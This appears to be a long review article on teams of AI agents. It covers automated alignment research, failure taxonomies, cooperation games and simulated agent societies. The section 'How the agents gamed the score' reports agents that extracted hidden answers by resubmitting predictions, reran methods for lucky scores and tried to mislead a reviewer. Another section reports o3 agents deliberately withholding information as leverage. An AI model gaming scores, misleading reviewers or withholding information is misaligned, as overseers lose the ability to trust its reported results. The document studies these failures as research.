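Anthropic has tested teams of agents on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). The weak model stands in for people who will have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

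The score was the "performance gap recovered":

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

Here, "student" is the strong model's accuracy after training on the weak teacher's labels, and "ceiling" is its accuracy after training on the correct labels. For example, if the accuracies are 60% for the teacher, 75% for the student and 80% for the ceiling, the PGR is 0.75.

The nine agents each worked on their own copy of the problem but shared their code and posted findings to a forum. After five days and 800 agent-hours, which cost about $18,000, their best method had a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.97 on predicting which of two chat responses people prefer. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents were free to invent new methods and could test far more of them than two people could in a week.

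Wen and colleagues compared two teams of nine agents that started differently. In one team, each agent received a different, deliberately vague direction, such as reweighting the training data. In the other, the agents chose their own directions and soon concentrated on a few similar approaches. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that this second team reached almost three times the human score, so its score was below about 0.69. Giving the agents different directions improved the result substantially without adding any agents.

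In preliminary tests, agents did worse with more detailed guidance, whether they had to follow a fixed workflow or choose from a list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance. They also used one another's findings better when the whole collection was copied into their own workspace than when they had to search it by keyword.

The best method also worked on two other tasks, with a PGR of 0.94 in maths and 0.47 in programming. The second-best reached 0.75 in maths but lowered performance in programming. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was only half a point, which could have been due to chance.

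### Five agents on ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) extended this work to ten problems, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and giving in to attempts to bypass safety rules. For each problem, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for ways to mitigate it by retraining a small open model. Anthropic's blog had earlier published the study under a broader title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

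The agents received a survey of the literature before starting. Each agent then repeatedly proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, and posted the score and code for the others to use. On all ten problems, the method with the highest score also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen.

As in April, the agents converged on similar methods. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and on power seeking, 95% trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. This time, convergence didn't seem to matter. Scores kept rising while the variety of methods stayed flat or fell slightly, and giving five agents different ideas that came from human researchers didn't help.

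The two studies may differ because of what the agents already knew. In April, the existing methods worked badly, so it helped to look in many places. In August, the literature survey pointed the agents to approaches that already worked fairly well, so they could make progress by refining those. The agents in April also received vague suggestions for directions, while those in August had to start by carrying out a specific idea.

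Chen and colleagues also tested the value of sharing by running the sycophancy project without the forum. The agents closed 17.1% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 23.3% with the forum. Chen and colleagues call this result suggestive, and each figure comes from a single run. In a separate comparison, which removed the literature survey, the complete system scored 29.4%. The complete system's two scores, which may come from different points in a run, therefore differ by about as much as the scores with and without the forum.

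For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years of experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

The experimental setup strongly favoured the agents. They could learn from each result and try again, while the researchers submitted ideas without seeing how they scored. The agents' score was also the best of about 150 methods per problem, compared with about four human ideas. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. The result better supports the claim that many cheap attempts can make up for not having an expert's first guess. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

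Two teams of 12 agents also ran for a week on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. These teams improved all ten behaviours together, but neither had a smaller team for comparison.

In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the retrained model scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the released version. This result is more encouraging than April's attempt at production scale, but the agent had been optimising its data for the same audit, and the early version had already received some alignment training.

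### How the agents gamed the score

In both experiments, some agents found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On the April maths task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct, so it ignored the weak teacher. On the programming task, agents tested the code by running it instead of training a model to judge it.

Agents also extracted the hidden answers from the scoring program. An agent would submit its predictions, change one and submit again. If the score went up, the new prediction was right. Wen and colleagues hadn't anticipated any of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries.

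The August experiment gave agents fewer ways to cheat. They submitted a trained model instead of predictions, and another copy of Claude had to approve their code first. Chen and colleagues still found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent reran an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by chance. In ten, it copied the format of a test into the training data, and in eight, it tried to mislead the reviewer (some attempts involved more than one of these). Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its problem, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked.

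Reruns are a particular concern for large teams because each extra agent makes a lucky best score more likely. A final test that agents can't use during the search removes most of this problem, and the August study had one.

### When no score tells the agents what to do

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis and colleagues, argues that important parts of alignment research are hard to check. Automated research on these parts could contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, which could make people falsely confident that a system is safe. Adding more agents would help little if they all missed the same errors.

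Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research that has no automatic score. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who wrote those papers to review the results as they would a conference submission. One paper was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. For each project, a Claude Opus 4.8 agent that could start subagents had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to powerful computers.

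The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed broken machines and ran hundreds of experiments. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They criticised the choice of data and experiments, the weak support for the conclusions and the unclear writing. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different harness failed in similar ways.

Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent, so a lack of computation doesn't explain these failures. One agent had planned to explore for 42 hours and test three methods, but after five hours it settled on the first method and dropped the others. AI reviewers repeatedly rejected the drafts and identified many of the flaws that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly added caveats instead of redesigning the research.

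A team of agents might have avoided some of this. If each of the three planned methods had gone to a different agent, no single early result could have ended the exploration. Assigning directions to agents did help in Anthropic's April experiment. But Kirgis and colleagues didn't test a team, and someone would still have had to recognise which line of work was worth pursuing.

The study covers only two questions, and the reviewers knew that agents had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the problem. Still, the scores were far below the level needed for acceptance. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant gaming of results, but the agents often replaced ambitious claims with negative findings. In Anthropic's experiments, by contrast, agents sometimes pursued a score too hard.

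### Proposed rules for thousands of agents

Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026), in *A Society of Researchers*, propose organising large populations of research agents the way human science is organised. They argue that a central planner can't know which questions will be productive, and that agents without any organisation duplicate work and follow one another.

In their design, a person called the mayor announces a broad topic and a budget. Lead agents, called principal investigators, either submit a proposal or explain why the work isn't worth doing. Three AI judges then score each proposal separately, one for its method, one for its value and one for its boldness. The best proposals receive "credit", which means dollars of computing time, and each funded investigator directs a group of about a hundred agents.

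Some investigators are sceptics, who compete for credit by replicating or refuting other laboratories' results. They can't exchange messages with the agents whose work they check. Laboratories share results at periodic conferences, because communities that share everything immediately can settle too early on a wrong answer. In AgentRxiv and Anthropic's forums, by contrast, agents could read new findings immediately.

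Asaria and colleagues have built a society of research agents, but the evidence from it is preliminary. Their count of about ten thousand researchers includes every agent that has ever done research there, so it isn't the size of a team working on one question. The society's laboratories submitted about 150 proposals, and a few tens received funding.

In the main result, one laboratory reported that training a smaller language model first and then enlarging it reached the same quality with about 30% less computation, even counting the computation used to train the smaller model. Other laboratories in the society tested the claim and didn't all agree, and no outside researchers had reviewed the papers. In one project, an agent mistook another laboratory's experiment for its own earlier work and cited the results.

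The society attempted its own replications and recorded the disagreement, as the rules were meant to ensure. This shows that the rules can operate, but not that they produce better research than a simpler arrangement. Asaria and colleagues say they haven't yet compared their society with a planner or an unorganised group using the same amount of computation. They cite one small precedent by Liu and colleagues (2025), in which 16 agents with review panels and reputations produced findings that were better and more novel than those of independent agents on the same budget.

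### More researchers or more computation

Another copy of the same model mainly adds working hours, whereas another human researcher also brings different training and ideas. Asaria and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Si and colleagues in which a language model generated 4,000 research ideas, of which only about 200 (5%) weren't duplicates. Asking more copies of the model the same question would probably have produced mostly repeats.

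The extra hours are still useful when experiments need few resources and a program can score them. In the August study, five agents tried about 150 methods per problem in up to two days. One agent working at the same rate would need up to ten days. It might use its attempts better, since it could see every earlier result before choosing the next experiment, while parallel agents must choose before the others finish. The AgentRxiv results fit this, since the extra laboratories mainly saved time.

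Additional copies of an agent seem to help beyond the computation they add when they work on different things. The best evidence is the April experiment, where the same number of agents did much better with different starting directions. But it compared only one team of each kind, and the August study found no such benefit. None of these studies compared, for example, five agents with 50 on the same total budget, so they don't show at what size a research team stops improving.

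## How teams of agents fail

Researchers read execution traces to find out what went wrong in failed runs, because a benchmark score doesn't show this. The traces record what each agent wrote, which tools it called and what the tools returned. They can run to thousands of lines, and two readers can attribute the same failure to different causes, so much of the work goes into making readers' judgments consistent.

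### How a failure taxonomy is made

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) introduced MAST, a list of failure types that many later studies use as a reference. To build it, six people with experience of agent systems examined more than 150 traces from five systems, starting without fixed categories. They gave each problem a short label, compared it with the existing labels, and continued until new traces stopped producing new kinds of problem. This took each person over 20 hours.

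Three annotators then labelled the same five traces separately, compared their answers, and rewrote, split or merged the definitions that had caused disagreement. They tested the new definitions on fresh traces. Their measure of agreement was Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of judgements on which two annotators agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two annotators read 100 traces, each finds a certain failure in ten of them, and only five of those are the same traces. They agree on 90 traces, which sounds impressive. But two people who each marked ten traces at random would agree on 82, so κ is only 0.44.

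Agreement between the annotators, measured by kappa, was 0.24 in the first round, 0.92 in the second and 0.84 in the third. The paper's headline figure of 0.88 is the average of the last two rounds, which covered ten traces. The annotators had written the definitions together, so people who hadn't helped write them might agree less. Kappa was 0.79 on two other systems that the annotators hadn't used to write the definitions.

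Agreement on other taxonomies has been lower. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts reached a kappa of only 0.40 on one type of coordination failure. Annotators in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) started at 0.3 to 0.4, mostly because of borderline cases, and later checks gave 0.61 to 0.79. Even when kappa is high, the labelled problem may not have caused the failure, because kappa measures only how consistently people apply the labels.

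Cemri and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model label the remaining traces, bringing the total to more than 200. They tested o1 on the five traces from the third round, where its kappa with the human annotators was 0.77 when it was given examples of each failure and 0.58 when it was not. With examples, it found 77% of the failures that people had marked, and 83% of its labels were right. In Khatua and colleagues' coding experiment, a model's labels similarly matched those of human experts in 48 of 50 cases. But in *BenchTrace* (2026), two models that labelled the same failures had kappas between 0.23 and 0.64, so frequencies based on one model's labels are approximate.

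### The 14 failure modes in MAST

The seven systems included MetaGPT and ChatDev, which imitate software companies, and Magentic-One, a general-purpose team with a lead agent. They ran on GPT-4o and Claude 3. Six of them succeeded on between 13% and 59% of their tasks, though only MetaGPT and ChatDev had the same tasks. In the April 2025 version of the study, the recorded failures break down as follows:

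| Group | Failure modes, with share of all recorded failures | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Repeating steps (17.1%), disobeying the task description (11.0%), not recognising when the task is finished (9.8%), losing the conversation history (3.3%), disobeying the assigned role (0.5%) | 41.8% |
| Misalignment between agents | Acting against one's own reasoning (14.0%), not asking for clarification (11.6%), drifting off the task (7.2%), restarting the conversation (2.3%), withholding information (1.7%), ignoring another agent's input (0.2%) | 36.9% |
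| Verification | Stopping too early (7.8%), checking too little or not at all (6.8%), checking incorrectly (6.7%) | 21.3% |

One trace from each group shows what the labels mean in practice.

In one specification failure, a user asked ChatDev for a standard Wordle game with a daily five-letter word, and the team wrote a game with a small, fixed list of words. When the user ruled out a fixed list and asked for a new random word each day, the team used a fixed list again and added new bugs.

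In one case of misalignment between agents, a supervisor agent told a phone agent to log in with an email address and a password. The phone agent read in the documentation that the username was a phone number, but it didn't tell the supervisor, and the supervisor didn't ask. The login failed repeatedly, and the agents didn't complete the task.

*Verification.* ChatDev wrote a chess program that accepted illegal moves but passed every review. The reviewing agent checked things like whether the code compiled, but not whether the program followed the rules of chess.

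The published percentages are consistent with a total of 601 recorded failures, or about three per trace. Two modes can occur only between agents, withholding information and ignoring another agent's input, and together they account for 11 of the failures. The most common mode in the misalignment group, with 84 failures, is an agent acting against its own reasoning, which a lone agent can also do. Counting the whole group as trouble between agents would therefore overstate how often such trouble was recorded. However, a team's design can also cause failures that look individual. Cemri and colleagues attribute repeated steps partly to systems that force agents through a fixed sequence of turns.

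MAST also leaves out coordination overhead in tasks that succeed. In one successful trace, an orchestrator and a Spotify agent took ten rounds of conversation to fetch ten songs, although the Spotify agent could have fetched them all at once.

### How much better prompts and structure helped

Cemri and colleagues then tried to improve ChatDev, which was solving about 25% of the small programming tasks it was tested on. Clearer descriptions of the agents' roles raised the success rate by 9.4 percentage points. Checking whether the program met the user's overall goals, in addition to the existing code checks, raised it by 15.6 points. Both versions used the same model and user prompts as the original.

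The paper presents this as evidence that many failures come from how a system is designed. The gains show that ChatDev wasn't getting the most out of GPT-4o, but a stronger model might not have needed the same repairs, and even the better version failed on about 60% of the tasks. The test may also have been small, since gains of 9.4 and 15.6 points match three and five extra successes in 32 tasks.

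MAST also doesn't show whether a single agent would have failed too. Testing that would require running one agent with the same model and tools on the same tasks, then labelling its traces. A single GPT-4o agent, for example, might also have used a fixed word list. The taxonomy also can't show how failure rates change with the number of agents, because the systems organised their agents differently and most also had different tasks. A difference between two systems could therefore have causes other than team size.

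### Finding the agent and step responsible

A developer who wants to fix a team needs to know which agent made the mistake that mattered. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define a *decisive error* as a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If i is the agent, t the step, and Z equals 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, the mistake is decisive when

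Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run with step t corrected) = 0.

If a run has several decisive errors, the earliest one counts.

The Who&When dataset contains 184 failures from 127 teams. An algorithm designed 126 of the teams to suit particular questions, and people built the other, Magentic-One, by hand. Three experts read the logs to identify the agent and step responsible for each failure, which took about 84 hours in total, or 27 minutes per failure. Before discussing their answers, they were unsure of 15% to 30% of them.

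Zhang and colleagues then had language models look for the mistake in each log in three ways: reading the whole log at once, going through it step by step until they found a mistake, or repeatedly choosing which half of the remaining log contained it. The best method for identifying the agent that made the mistake was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for identifying the step where it happened was right only 14.2% of the time.

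Accuracy has since improved a lot, especially for teams designed by the algorithm. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports results with Claude Opus 5, and *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) gives the step accuracies from 2025:

| Method | Correct step, algorithm-designed teams | Correct step, hand-built team |
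|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | 25.5% | 8.8% |
| Opus 5, reading step by step | 42.4% | 25.9% |
| Opus 5 with influence graphs | 55.2% | 29.3% |

With influence graphs, Opus 5 correctly named the agent at fault in 71.2% of the algorithm-designed teams' failures and 63.8% of the hand-built team's. The hand-built team's percentages fit a set of 58 logs, so the graphs added only two correct answers for that team. Most of the progress on its failures since 2025 therefore seems to come from the newer model.

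Methods that miss the exact step where a failure occurred often come close. In *DeFA* (2026), a plain step-by-step method found the exact step in 22% to 27% of the Who&When failures but came within three steps in about 60%, which could often be close enough to help a developer. Guessing from position alone can also inflate exact scores, because the labelled steps tend to fall at predictable positions in the log. *Structural Baselines Matter* therefore reports how much a method improves on such guesses. It also cites work arguing that it often makes no sense to blame a single step.

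A newer dataset, Who&When Pro, avoids some of this guesswork. According to *ReCast* (2026), it was built by inserting one error into each of many successful runs and keeping the 12,326 runs that then failed. The cause of each failure is therefore known, although an inserted error may be easier to spot than a natural one. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) tests only on the dataset's multi-agent runs because, it reports, methods already find nearly all the errors in the single-agent ones. Dividing work among agents seems to make mistakes harder to trace, and success rates don't measure that difficulty.

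### When helping costs nothing

An agent that doesn't pass on information may have failed to notice that anyone needed it, or it may have chosen to keep it. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) uses a game to distinguish these two cases. Ten copies of one model play for 20 rounds, with 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget, divided among them. Each agent always has two tasks, each requiring four pieces. A public directory lists which agent holds each piece.

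Agents can send as many messages as they like, and an agent that shares a piece keeps it. All of them are prompted to maximise the group's total revenue and to cooperate. But each agent's own revenue comes only from its own tasks, so sharing does not change it. The best policy is to request every missing piece, send whatever others request, and submit each task as soon as it is ready. A program that follows this policy completes 204 tasks.

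Yadav and colleagues then automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one condition, the harness made all the requests, and the agents only had to answer them and submit their tasks. If a team still did badly, it was presumably unwilling to share. In the other, the harness answered every request truthfully, so a team that did badly was presumably unable to ask for the right pieces or submit its work. The scores are percentages of the program's 204 tasks:

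| Model | Ordinary game | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

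Gemini 2.5 Flash agents clearly failed through inability, since they shared information readily but were bad at asking for it. OpenAI's o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini show the opposite pattern, and Yadav and colleagues conclude that these models deliberately withhold information.

Other evidence supports this for o3. In the private notes that agents wrote before acting, 39.3% of o3's entries contained phrases about withholding or leverage, and in one o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had no such entries. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a model's notes may rationalise its choices instead of causing them. Giving agents a bonus of 10% of a task's value for each piece they shared raised o3's output from 34 tasks to 100. But in the ordinary game, o3 submitted only 44.6% of the tasks for which it already had every piece, so it also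 failed at something other than sharing.

The conclusion is doubtful for o3-mini. Its score fell from 50.4% to 17.2% when the requests were automated, although automation should make the game easier. In the ordinary game, o3-mini answered about 95% of requests, and its notes contained almost no language about withholding. The harness sent requests for every missing piece to every listed holder in every round, so the messages may have overwhelmed o3-mini. The experiment can't fully separate unwillingness from overload. Of the two, overload is more likely to get worse as teams grow.

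Across the eight models, general capability had almost no correlation with performance (r = 0.16, p = 0.71), so the study doesn't show that more capable models cooperate less. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the more capable models, performed best. Most of the weaker teams improved when the prompt spelled out the best policy. GPT-5-mini's output rose from 79 tasks to 157.

### From ten agents to twenty

Yadav and colleagues repeated the ordinary game with 20 agents. Each share in the table is the number of completed tasks divided by the approximate maximum, which is 200 for 10 agents and 400 for 20.

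| Model | Tasks, 10 agents | Tasks, 20 agents | Share of maximum, 10 agents | Share of maximum, 20 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161.0 | 292.6 | 80.5% | 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132.0 | 203.6 | 66.0% | 50.9% |
| o3-mini | 102.8 | 187.0 | 51.4% | 46.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.4 | 81.6 | 42.2% | 20.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 75.2 | 121.4 | 37.6% | 30.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.2 | 108.4 | 31.1% | 27.1% |
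| o3 | 34.4 | 73.4 | 17.2% | 18.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.8 | 27.0 | 5.9% | 6.8% |

As the number of agents grew, total output rose for seven of the eight models, but output per agent fell for six. Each new agent brought two tasks of its own, so the amount of work grew too, and the results don't show how larger teams would handle a fixed amount of work.

The paper reports a much steeper decline, with o3's "pipeline efficiency" falling from 44.6% to 18.4%. But the 44.6% is the share of ready tasks that o3 submitted, while the 18.4% is its completed tasks divided by 400. Measured the same way at both sizes, o3's efficiency rose from 17.2% to 18.4%. The same mismatch exaggerates the decline for almost every other model.

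The response rates with 20 agents look unreliable as well. The published rate is 0.85 times the ten-agent rate, to the last digit, for all eight models and for the program that follows the best policy. Separate measurements are unlikely to produce that pattern. The task totals don't have this problem, so they are the better evidence.

### How errors build up over many steps

Small error rates become large ones when each step depends on the one before. If a task has 20 steps, each step succeeds 95% of the time, and any uncorrected error ruins the result, the whole task succeeds with probability

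0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

Now suppose a checker examines every step and catches half of the errors, and the agent then corrects them. The error rate per step falls from 5% to 2.5%, and the task succeeds with probability

0.975²⁰ ≈ 0.60.

With a checker that caught 90% of the errors, the probability that none goes uncaught would rise to about 90%. More generally, with n steps, an error rate of e per step and a checker that catches a share c of the errors, that probability is (1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ.

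The success rate depends partly on where the checking happens. If the checker sees only the finished result, catches half of the failed runs and makes the team start again each time, the final success rate is 53%, even with unlimited restarts. A checker can also do harm. If it catches half of the errors but leads agents to spoil 1% of the correct steps, the success rate falls from 60% to 50%.

None of this depends on how many agents do the work. One agent taking 20 steps has the same 36% chance as 20 agents taking one step each. A team does worse if dividing the task adds steps. Five handovers that each succeed 95% of the time would lower the chance to 28%. A team does better if its members notice mistakes that the original agent would have missed. (The 17.2-fold error amplification that Kim and colleagues report measures something else.)

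Agents in real teams don't always check what they receive from each other. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a pipeline in which later agents gave a confident probability without checking whether earlier ones had found any substantial evidence. The formula is also too pessimistic for some tasks, because it assumes that every uncorrected error is fatal. Zhang and colleagues note that a failed run often contains several mistakes, only some of which are decisive. An agent that can run tests may also find and repair a mistake many steps after it was made.

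### Newer models and better structure

Cemri and colleagues predict that better models won't be enough to eliminate the failures in MAST, because organisations of highly capable people also fail when they are badly structured. They can't test this prediction on their own traces, which come from older models, and the evidence from newer models is indirect.

Agents seem to have become better at following a joint procedure, since Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better on AgentsNet than the older, smaller Gemini 2.0 Flash. Newer models also seem to be better at spotting mistakes, based on the Who&When results, so they should be better checkers. Stopping too early has been a more persistent problem. In September 2026, the lone GPT-5.6 Sol agent in Zhan and colleagues' experiment still needed reminders to keep working.

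Using more capable models hasn't clearly reduced how much performance agents lose by working together. In Khatua and colleagues' experiments, pairs of GPT-5 agents lost about as large a share of the single agent's performance as pairs of Qwen3-30B agents did. Changing how the agents are organized has had clearer effects. When Cursor changed its harness but kept the same models, merge conflicts and duplicated designs fell sharply. Whether an agent conforms to a wrong majority depends partly on how many other answers it reads.

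A team's structure also determines which failures can happen. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studied teams whose agents each keep a private context. It argues that three MAST modes don't arise in such teams because they presuppose a shared process: repeating steps, losing the conversation history and restarting the conversation. Those three made up about 23% of the failures that Cemri and colleagues recorded. But teams with private contexts also fail in ways that MAST doesn't include, such as never discovering that one of their members has the capability they need.

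## Simulated societies of agents

Researchers also run large groups of agents in virtual towns or on virtual social networks to see whether they behave like people. Most of these agents have no shared task, and the simulations usually have no task score or single-agent baseline, so they can't show whether a thousand agents get more done than one. (MacNet's networks of over a thousand agents did have tasks.) But the simulations include some of the largest groups of agents ever run, and a few experiments vary group size.

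### How a simulation works

An influential early example is Smallville, a virtual town of 25 agents running on GPT-3.5, described in *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023). A paragraph of text describes each agent's job and relationships. The software tracks the position of every agent and object and sends each agent a description of nearby events. Each agent plans its day, divides the plan into smaller steps and changes it when something unexpected happens, such as breakfast burning on the stove.

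Everything an agent observes goes into a list of memories, which soon outgrows the context window. Before each decision, the harness therefore retrieves the memories with the highest scores, where

score = recency + importance + relevance,

and each part runs from 0 to 1. Recency shrinks by 0.5% for every hour of game time since the agent last used the memory, so before rescaling it falls to 89% after a day and 43% after a week. For importance, the model rates each event from 1 to 10. It gave 2 to cleaning a room and 8 to asking someone on a date. Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the current situation. Two or three times a day, the agent also draws general conclusions from recent memories, such as that a student is dedicated to his research, and stores those too.

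To test this design, Park and colleagues interviewed the agents and had 100 people rank the answers by how believable they were. The full design's answers ranked above those from versions with parts of the memory removed and above those that crowdworkers wrote in character.

### A believable party

In the best-known run, Park and colleagues gave one agent, Isabella, the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party. After two days of game time, 13 of the 25 agents, including Isabella, knew about it. Five of the 12 invited agents came. Of the seven who didn't come, three said they had other commitments, and four said they were interested but had made no plan to go.

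A real party might go this way, so the result counts in favour of the simulation. On a software project, the same result would mean that seven of twelve agents failed to turn up for a job. Forgetting things, getting distracted or spending the afternoon in a bar can make an agent believable, but it doesn't help a team. Some of the agents' less believable habits might not help either. Isabella rarely turned down a suggestion, even when it didn't fit her character, and gradually took on other agents' interests.

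### Villages in Minecraft

*Project Sid* (2024), a report by the company Altera, studied larger groups in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make things from them. Altera's agents talk and act at the same time, using separate calls to the model. Without a central controller to keep its words and actions consistent, an agent might answer "Sure thing!" to a request for a pickaxe and then go exploring, while the other agent tries to mine without one.

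In one of Altera's experiments, 30 agents with the same personality and the same goal of creating an efficient village settled into roles such as farmer, miner and guard. The roles did not last when Altera removed the software that tracked other agents' intentions. Altera gives no measure of whether villages with specialists produced more. The workers in *Agensh* also specialised, but their teams received a test score.

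The agents could also follow a common rule and change it. In a village with a 20% tax, 25 agents handed over about 20% of their items. After they voted to cut the rate to between 5% and 10%, they paid 9%. When Altera ignored the votes and kept the 20% rate, payments stayed the same.

Altera ran more than 1,000 agents at once, but this overloaded the game server and some agents stopped responding, so the largest run it analysed had 500. In that run, 20 agents acting as priests spread Pastafarianism, a joke religion, and the number of converts was still rising after two hours. Altera counted agents as direct converts if they used the words "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster", so an agent that mentioned the religion only to reject it would also count.

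The measure closest to a task score is the number of different items that agents collected. Agents averaged 17 different items each in half an hour. In a longer test, 49 agents together found about 320 of Minecraft's roughly 1,000 items within four hours, and then the total levelled off. This total counts each item once, however many agents find it. The agents started too far apart to interact, so the plateau is a limit on what they could do separately and is not evidence about cooperation.

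### Shortcuts for a million agents

Simulating 25 agents for two days of game time cost Park and colleagues thousands of dollars. At that price, a million agents would have cost at least $40 million. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes large simulations as a trade-off between computing power, running time, the number of agents and how accurately each one behaves.

*OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulated the social networks X and Reddit with up to a million agents. Much of the reduction in computation comes from scheduling when agents are active. Each agent has 24 probabilities, one for each hour of the day, which determine how often it is active. If 2% of a million agents are active at a given moment, the model makes 20,000 decisions instead of a million. Some actions don't require a call to the model.

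The agents also can't read everything, so a recommendation system chooses a few posts for each. On the simulated Reddit, it ranks posts by

h = log₁₀(max(|u − d|, 1)) + sign(u − d) · (t − t₀)/45,000,

where u and d are the votes for and against a post, t is the time of posting in seconds and t₀ is a fixed starting date. For posts with more votes for than against, having ten times the lead is worth as much as being 12.5 hours newer. An agent therefore reads about the same amount in a population of a million as in a population of a thousand, which avoids the overload of a network where everyone reads everyone.

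A simulation can use less compute by letting one model decision stand for many people. According to Yang and colleagues' comparison of simulators, AgentTorch represents 8.4 million people by asking the model how a type of person, such as an age group, would act. The model therefore makes far fewer separate decisions than there are people in the simulation.

*OASIS* reports that, in experiments with hundreds to tens of thousands of agents, larger populations showed stronger group effects and produced more diverse and more helpful opinions. Some of the added diversity would probably appear even if the agents never interacted, because each new agent has a different profile. Writing a helpful comment is also a much smaller achievement than finishing a piece of work.

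### Checking simulations against human data

Yang and colleagues tested whether their agents spread information as people do, using 198 real cases from Twitter that each involved 100 to 700 users. They gave the agents the real users' profiles, contacts and earlier posts, then compared how messages spread in the simulation and on Twitter. They report that the simulation followed the main trends, but that agents were more likely than people to copy the majority. Software generated many of the profiles and connections in the largest populations, so no matching group of real people exists.

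Later simulations have also aimed to reproduce human behaviour on a large scale. AgentSociety, by Piao and colleagues (2025), involved over 10,000 agents, according to *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025). In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) lists it among the simulations that produce human-like patterns, in its case the polarisation of opinions. He asked a DeepSeek model to update an attitude after various conversation histories and found that earlier conversations had 47% of the weight of the latest one. In his model, this memory effect explains the polarisation, and it can be measured in a single agent.

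A match with human data can also come from how the simulation is built. Itkin gives the example of EconAgent, a simulated economy in which each household is an agent that decides every month whether to work and how much to spend. Its results agreed with Okun's law, the observation that economies produce less when unemployment is high, with a correlation of −0.918. When Itkin replaced the agents' decisions about whether to work with coin tosses, the correlation was −0.998. The simulation calculates output almost directly from the number of people working, so any behaviour would have produced the law.

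EconAgent also reproduced the Phillips curve, the tendency of inflation to be high when unemployment is low. This result depends on what the agents do, but it is sensitive to the prompt. Using decisions from DeepSeek, Itkin got correlations from +0.04 to −0.73, depending on how the prompt described inflation and whether it asked the model to reason.

Itkin could run these tests cheaply because he replaced each agent with a simple formula, fitted to a few thousand of the model's decisions for less than a dollar. The formula also helps explain why results change with population size. With one of the prompts, the Phillips correlation strengthened from −0.34 with 20 households to −0.61 with 500. Each household followed the same formula at both sizes, so the correlation strengthened because averaging over more households reduced the noise, not because new behaviour appeared. Some of the stronger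 group effects in large simulations may have the same cause.

As with correlated votes, averaging works less well when agents share their mistakes. If 10,000 agents each misread a signal independently, the error in their average is about a hundredth of one agent's error. If they belong to 25 communities and everyone in a community makes the same error, the error in the average is a fifth of one agent's, however many members each community has.

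### The largest group that reaches consensus

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, made group size the main variable. Each agent holds one of two meaningless opinions, such as "k" or "z", and the group starts evenly split. The harness picks a random agent, shows it a list of the other agents and their opinions, and prompts it to choose which opinion to support. Each agent gets about ten turns. With 50 agents, GPT-4 Turbo groups reached full agreement in all 20 runs, and GPT-3.5 Turbo groups in none.

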